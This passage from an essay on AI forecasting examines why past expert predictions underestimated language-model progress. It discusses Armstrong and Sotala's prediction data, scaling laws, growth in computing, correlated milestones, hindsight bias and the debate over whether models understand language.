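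Armstrong and Sotala checked whether older predictions usually put human-level AI about the same number of years away. They used 95 predictions that gave a date, from a collection going back to 1950. Of the 62 predictions they counted as expert, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). They also tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them. They rejected this idea because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

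Their best-known conclusion, that experts and non-experts predict alike, came from a mistake. As Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains, the spreadsheet column they used apparently recorded how someone had arrived at a prediction, not who had made it. Rodney Brooks and Ray Kurzweil appeared in both groups. Sotala accepted the correction in a 2016 post of the same name, and Armstrong recalculated the figures for four groups:

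| Group | 10–25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

Armstrong still saw a preference for dates 10 to 25 years away in every group but the last, though he called the data incredibly sparse. The preference was much weaker among ordinary AI researchers, the people most like those in the 2016 survey. The forecasters in his data had also chosen to announce a date, and AI Impacts (2015) found that surveys give dates roughly a decade later than such volunteers do. His 95 predictions are a small part of the total, since Zhang and colleagues cite a count of around 1,300 public predictions by 2018.

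Armstrong and Sotala also compared past predictions that had already failed with the whole collection, found the two alike, and inferred that recent predictions probably had the same faults. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out a flaw in this inference. Suppose that in 1990 equal numbers of people predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By 2012 the first two groups' predictions have failed, but the third group's can't have failed yet. Failed predictions are therefore shorter than average even if forecasting methods never change, so their resemblance to the whole collection can't show that methods stayed the same. Directly comparing predictions made before and after 2000 gives better evidence, and the two sets did put AI a similar number of years away.

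A forecaster can reasonably keep predicting that a breakthrough is the same number of years away, even as years pass. If a breakthrough has a 10% chance of arriving each year, whatever has happened before, the chance that it will have arrived passes 50% after about six and a half years. After five years without it, the wait for a 50% chance is still six and a half years, so the forecaster is right to move the predicted date back by five years.

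This defence works only while researchers learn nothing relevant. It may excuse some of the HLMI forecasts. Donald Michie's survey of 63 people in the early 1970s had a median of fifty years, though it seems to have offered no choice between twenty and fifty, and the 2016 survey's aggregate was 45 years. But it does not excuse the language forecasts of 2022, which respondents gave after two years with GPT-3. Researchers also moved away from the customary wait for HLMI after seeing ChatGPT and GPT-4, when their combined forecast dropped from 37 years to 24 in little more than a year.

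### How much bigger models would help

Many people in the field now say they did not expect so much progress from making the same kind of network larger. If few researchers expected it, their forecasts should have been too late for tasks that a large model can learn from text, but not for physical tasks such as folding laundry. The 2016 survey results roughly fit this pattern.

The relation between size and performance became much clearer in January 2020, after most of the answers to the 2019 survey had come in. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained many transformers of different sizes and published the results as *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They measured each model's *loss*. To calculate it, one takes the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, and then the negative natural logarithm of that probability, and averages over a long text. (The models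 really work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) A lower loss means better guesses. When the model had enough data and training, the loss followed a simple formula:

loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ / *N*)^0.076

Here *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion, for which the formula gives losses of 2.30 and 1.60. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of e^(−2.30) ≈ 10% and e^(−1.60) ≈ 20% for the right next token. By this formula, a model more than a hundred times as large gives the right next token about twice the probability.

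A similar formula holds for computing power, with an exponent of about 0.05, so ten times as much computing power lowers the loss by about 11%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these figures, estimates that OpenAI used nearly 70 times as much computing power to train GPT-4 as GPT-3. That increase would lower the loss by about 19% under the formula.

Nobody could have predicted GPT-4's bar exam result from that number. The law predicts how well a model guesses words, not how well it writes essays or passes exams. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, makes this point in his own defence in *On being wrong about AI*, a post from December 2023. He writes that even with hindsight he knows of no principle from which he should have predicted what happened. In 2014, before his two years working with OpenAI, he thought one could build a far better chatbot by training it on all the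 text on the internet. He wondered why the experts weren't trying it, and assumed they had a good reason.

Some researchers had theoretical reasons for doubt. The learning theorist Misha Belkin commented under Aaronson's post that in 2010 he and his colleagues thought they understood learning theory reasonably well, and that it seemed to rule out the kind of progress that followed, with any method, in the foreseeable future. Doubts about scale lasted well beyond the scaling law. In mid-2022 Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed about 480 language-processing researchers on whether scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in their field. Only 17% agreed, but the respondents had guessed that 47% would.

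The 2016 survey contains evidence on the other side. Its organisers asked respondents to estimate how much less progress AI would have made over the previous decade if there had been less of one input to research.

| Imagined change over the past decade | Answers | Median loss of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 59 | 50% |
| Computing costs fell by a factor of 5, not 20 | 64 | 50% |
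| Half as much effort on training data | 71 | 40% |
| Half as much funding | 68 | 40% |
| Half as many researchers | 71 | 30% |

So the median respondent considered cheap computing as important as new ideas, and more important than people. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts the same, a factor of 5 is 54% as far as a factor of 20. If progress depends on the logarithm of computing power, as in the scaling law, there would have been 46% less progress had the price of computing fallen by a factor of 5 instead of 20. The median answer was almost exactly that. However, respondents read in the question that 5 was "around half as far on a log scale", which may have led some of them to write 50.

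Someone in 2016 who understood how much computing mattered to AI, but expected budgets to stay the same, would still have expected GPT-4's abilities to arrive later than they did. A twentyfold fall in cost over ten years means that the same money buys about 35% more computing each year, or eight times as much after seven years. But companies also began to spend far more. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used for leading models has grown by a factor of four or five a year since 2010. At four times a year, it grows by a factor of about 16,000 in seven years. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament also underestimated future training budgets, even though GPT-3 was already out.

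Armstrong and Sotala distinguish insight from "grind", meaning money and hard work. People predict grind fairly well, as managers do with a project, but nobody knows how to predict an insight. A researcher who thought that mastering language required a new insight had good reason to give a vague and distant date. Once the transformer had provided that insight, grind solved a large part of the problem.

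Surprise about scale explains the direction of the errors better than the two explanations above, but it can't fully explain it. The respondents of mid-2022 could have read the scaling law and used GPT-3, yet they predicted later dates for most language tasks than the respondents of 2016 had.

### One model, many milestones

The surveys asked about each task separately, but a single product, ChatGPT, met four language milestones in late 2022. Those four milestones are therefore weaker evidence about the accuracy of the forecasts than four independent developments would be.

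In an invented example, a forecaster correctly gives each of ten language tasks a 20% chance of being done by a certain date. On average, two tasks are done in every row of the table, and the rows differ only in how the tasks depend on each other.

| How the tasks are connected | Chance that six or more are done |
|---|---|
| Each needs its own invention | 0.6% |
| There is a 10% chance of a general model that does all ten; otherwise each needs its own invention | 10% |
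| Only a general model can do any of them | 20% |

In the second row, each task has an 11% chance if there is no general model, which keeps its total chance at 20%. Suppose six tasks are done. If we treat the tasks as separate inventions, this should happen about once in 160 tries, so the forecaster seems badly wrong. With even a small chance of a general model, it happens one time in ten and is only weak evidence against the forecaster.

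The Brier score has the same problem. In the last row, the forecaster scores 0.64 if the general model arrives and 0.04 if it doesn't. The average is 0.16, the same as with separate inventions, but the score depends on a single event. So the 2016 respondents' poor score on language, 0.34, might have come from one piece of bad luck. The transcription and coding systems that met two of the other milestones were separate products, but they too were transformers trained on huge amounts of data.

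The connection between tasks also helps explain why machines reached milestones in clusters, but not why they reached them early. Anyone who thought in 2016 that a general model might arrive by 2023 should have included that chance in their forecast for every task it could do. If respondents left it out, they made a mistake about the general model, and being asked about tasks one at a time may have encouraged it. A person asked only about phone banking will probably picture a phone-banking project, with its own obstacles and small team. Even Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who specialized in AI forecasting, had dismissed the idea of a general system that could do only half of human work.

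Bad luck also becomes a less plausible explanation each time the error recurs. Forecasters underestimated language models in the 2021 contest and again in the 2022 survey. Both errors involved the same technology, so they were not independent, but people had a chance to learn from the first before they made the second.

### What people remember having expected

The gap between "decades away" and the survey results may arise partly because people mean different things by "mastery of language." The phrase could mean writing a good school essay or doing everything an educated adult does with words. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that vague wording can make a forecast difficult or impossible to judge afterwards.

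Since 2022, several well-known researchers have said that progress surprised them. For three of them, we can compare this with something they said beforehand.

| | Said afterwards | Said beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | In 2023: he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or more | In 2015: computers would have common sense within a decade |
| Douglas Hofstadter | In 2023: he had expected anything remotely like a human mind to take hundreds of years | In 2011: clever engineers would solve the Winograd test by brute force |
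| Scott Aaronson | In 2023: he was wrong not to consider more seriously that AI might transform civilisation within a decade | In 2009: superhuman AI might plausibly take thousands of years |

None of the three contradicts himself. The long waits they describe are for minds that equal or surpass ours, while Hinton's and Hofstadter's earlier remarks about language-like abilities were much bolder. The surveys found the same division, with later dates for HLMI than for tasks. Bengio's statement to the Senate, quoted by Planned Obsolescence, gives no date.

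Aaronson's case is the best documented, because critics found the podcast in which he had made the remark. He had meant to express complete uncertainty. He now thinks that he used his ignorance as a reason to assume, in practice, that little would change, and that he demanded evidence only from people who predicted something dramatic. He also claims that most AI experts failed to foresee the rise of neural networks from about 2012, but the evidence he offers is several AI courses he took between 1998 and 2003. Ernest Davis, a co-author of the history of the Winograd test, replied that he himself had not seen the boom coming in 2010, 2016 or even 2019. GPT-2 was already out by then, so his admission is strong evidence about one well-informed expert.

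Psychologists have known for half a century that people's memories of their own predictions are unreliable. Before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. When later asked to recall their answers, the students tended to overstate the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. Gardner and Tetlock describe the same habit in pundits, who call an event inevitable once it has occurred and believe they had expected it.

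This bias would lead researchers to remember expecting GPT-4, so those who say they didn't are more credible. Their accounts still call for some caution. Some later experiments found that the bias can shrink or even reverse when an outcome is very surprising, because people reason that nobody could have predicted it. Journalists are also more likely to quote a famous scientist who is astonished than one who isn't. And Tegmark's story is mostly about what other people thought, which is harder to remember correctly than one's own opinion. The 2016 respondents and the language researchers of 2022 both misjudged what others thought even at the time.

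### Whether the models understand language

Some researchers deny that the forecasts were wrong, because they think no language model has mastered language. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, two computational linguists, made the best-known version of this argument in 2020. They imagine two people stranded on separate islands who exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything the messages are about, but it learns which replies usually follow which messages, then cuts the cable and answers in one person's place. It handles small talk well. Then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from sticks. The octopus cannot help, because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

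Bender and Koller conclude that meaning connects words to things outside language, and that nobody can learn this connection from words alone. The hallucinations in GPT-4's answers fit their account, because a system that has learned only what people tend to write has no way to detect that a fluent sentence is false.

One reply to the octopus argument is that language models do give useful advice about bears and sticks, even in situations no one has described before. Defenders of the argument can answer that the internet contains far more about bears than the octopus's cable carried, so the model has more patterns to draw on and still doesn't understand. But defenders who answer this way give up the prediction that made the argument testable. Armstrong and Sotala discussed this problem in 2012 using John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment meant to show that a program could behave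 exactly like a Chinese speaker without understanding a word. No behaviour could refute that claim, so they recommend looking for a weaker version that has observable consequences, even if its author would reject it. Here the weaker version might be that models trained on text will fail at tasks that depend on knowing the physical world. On many such tasks, models have done better than the critics expected.

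Language researchers are split. In the 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense. They answered before ChatGPT, so the figure may have changed.

Sceptics now more often cite a survey published in March 2025 by the AAAI, whose fellows had answered Etzioni's question in 2016. It had 475 respondents, most of them academics, and 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. That is a much larger goal than mastering language, so the result is not evidence that respondents thought GPT-4 had failed to master language.

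The dispute matters for Tegmark's claim but barely affects the scores. The survey milestones described tasks, such as writing an essay that would earn high grades, and a machine can do those whether or not it understands the subject. If mastery requires understanding in Bender and Koller's sense, experts who said in 2018 that mastery was decades away have not yet been proved wrong. But few people who are impressed by Tegmark's story would take it to be about that kind of understanding.

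### What each kind of study can separate

Researchers have used four kinds of study on these forecasts, and each can tell apart only some of the possible causes.

Framing experiments are the clearest test of whether opinions are settled. The organisers assign the wording at random, so a large difference between the groups must come from the wording or from chance. The experiments can't show which wording brings people closer to the truth. A more informative version would compare the effect of framing on people who had thought a lot about the subject with its effect on people who had not. If the effects were equal, lack of thought would be a poor explanation for them.

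Surveying the same people again shows whether individuals change their minds, because any change in the answers can't come from a change in who responded. Someone who relies on a customary period will predict the same number of years again. The 2019 panel was too small to settle this. A panel could also test memory, as Fischhoff and Beyth did, by asking members to recall their earlier forecasts before showing them the originals. With enough members, that would measure how much researchers' accounts of their past expectations differ from what they predicted.

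Surveys that recruit new people each time reach far more people and can detect a reaction to an event, such as the fall in the forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) after ChatGPT. But part of any shift may come from a change in whom the organisers invited.

Scored tournaments are most useful for distinguishing carelessness from a shared mistake. If the expert surveys had gone wrong only because busy people answered in a hurry, practised forecasters competing for money should have avoided the error. In 2021 they made the same kind of error about language models as the researchers, which suggests that both groups misjudged the technology. Disagreements about the future also persisted after long debate. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists and superforecasters had four months and a financial incentive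 to persuade each other, but neither group changed the other's views much.

The main limit of forecasting tournaments is that long-range predictions take years to test. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the questions that made superforecasters famous were mostly about events between a month and a year away. A tournament on the 2016 milestones would have had to run for almost seven years to reach GPT-4's release.
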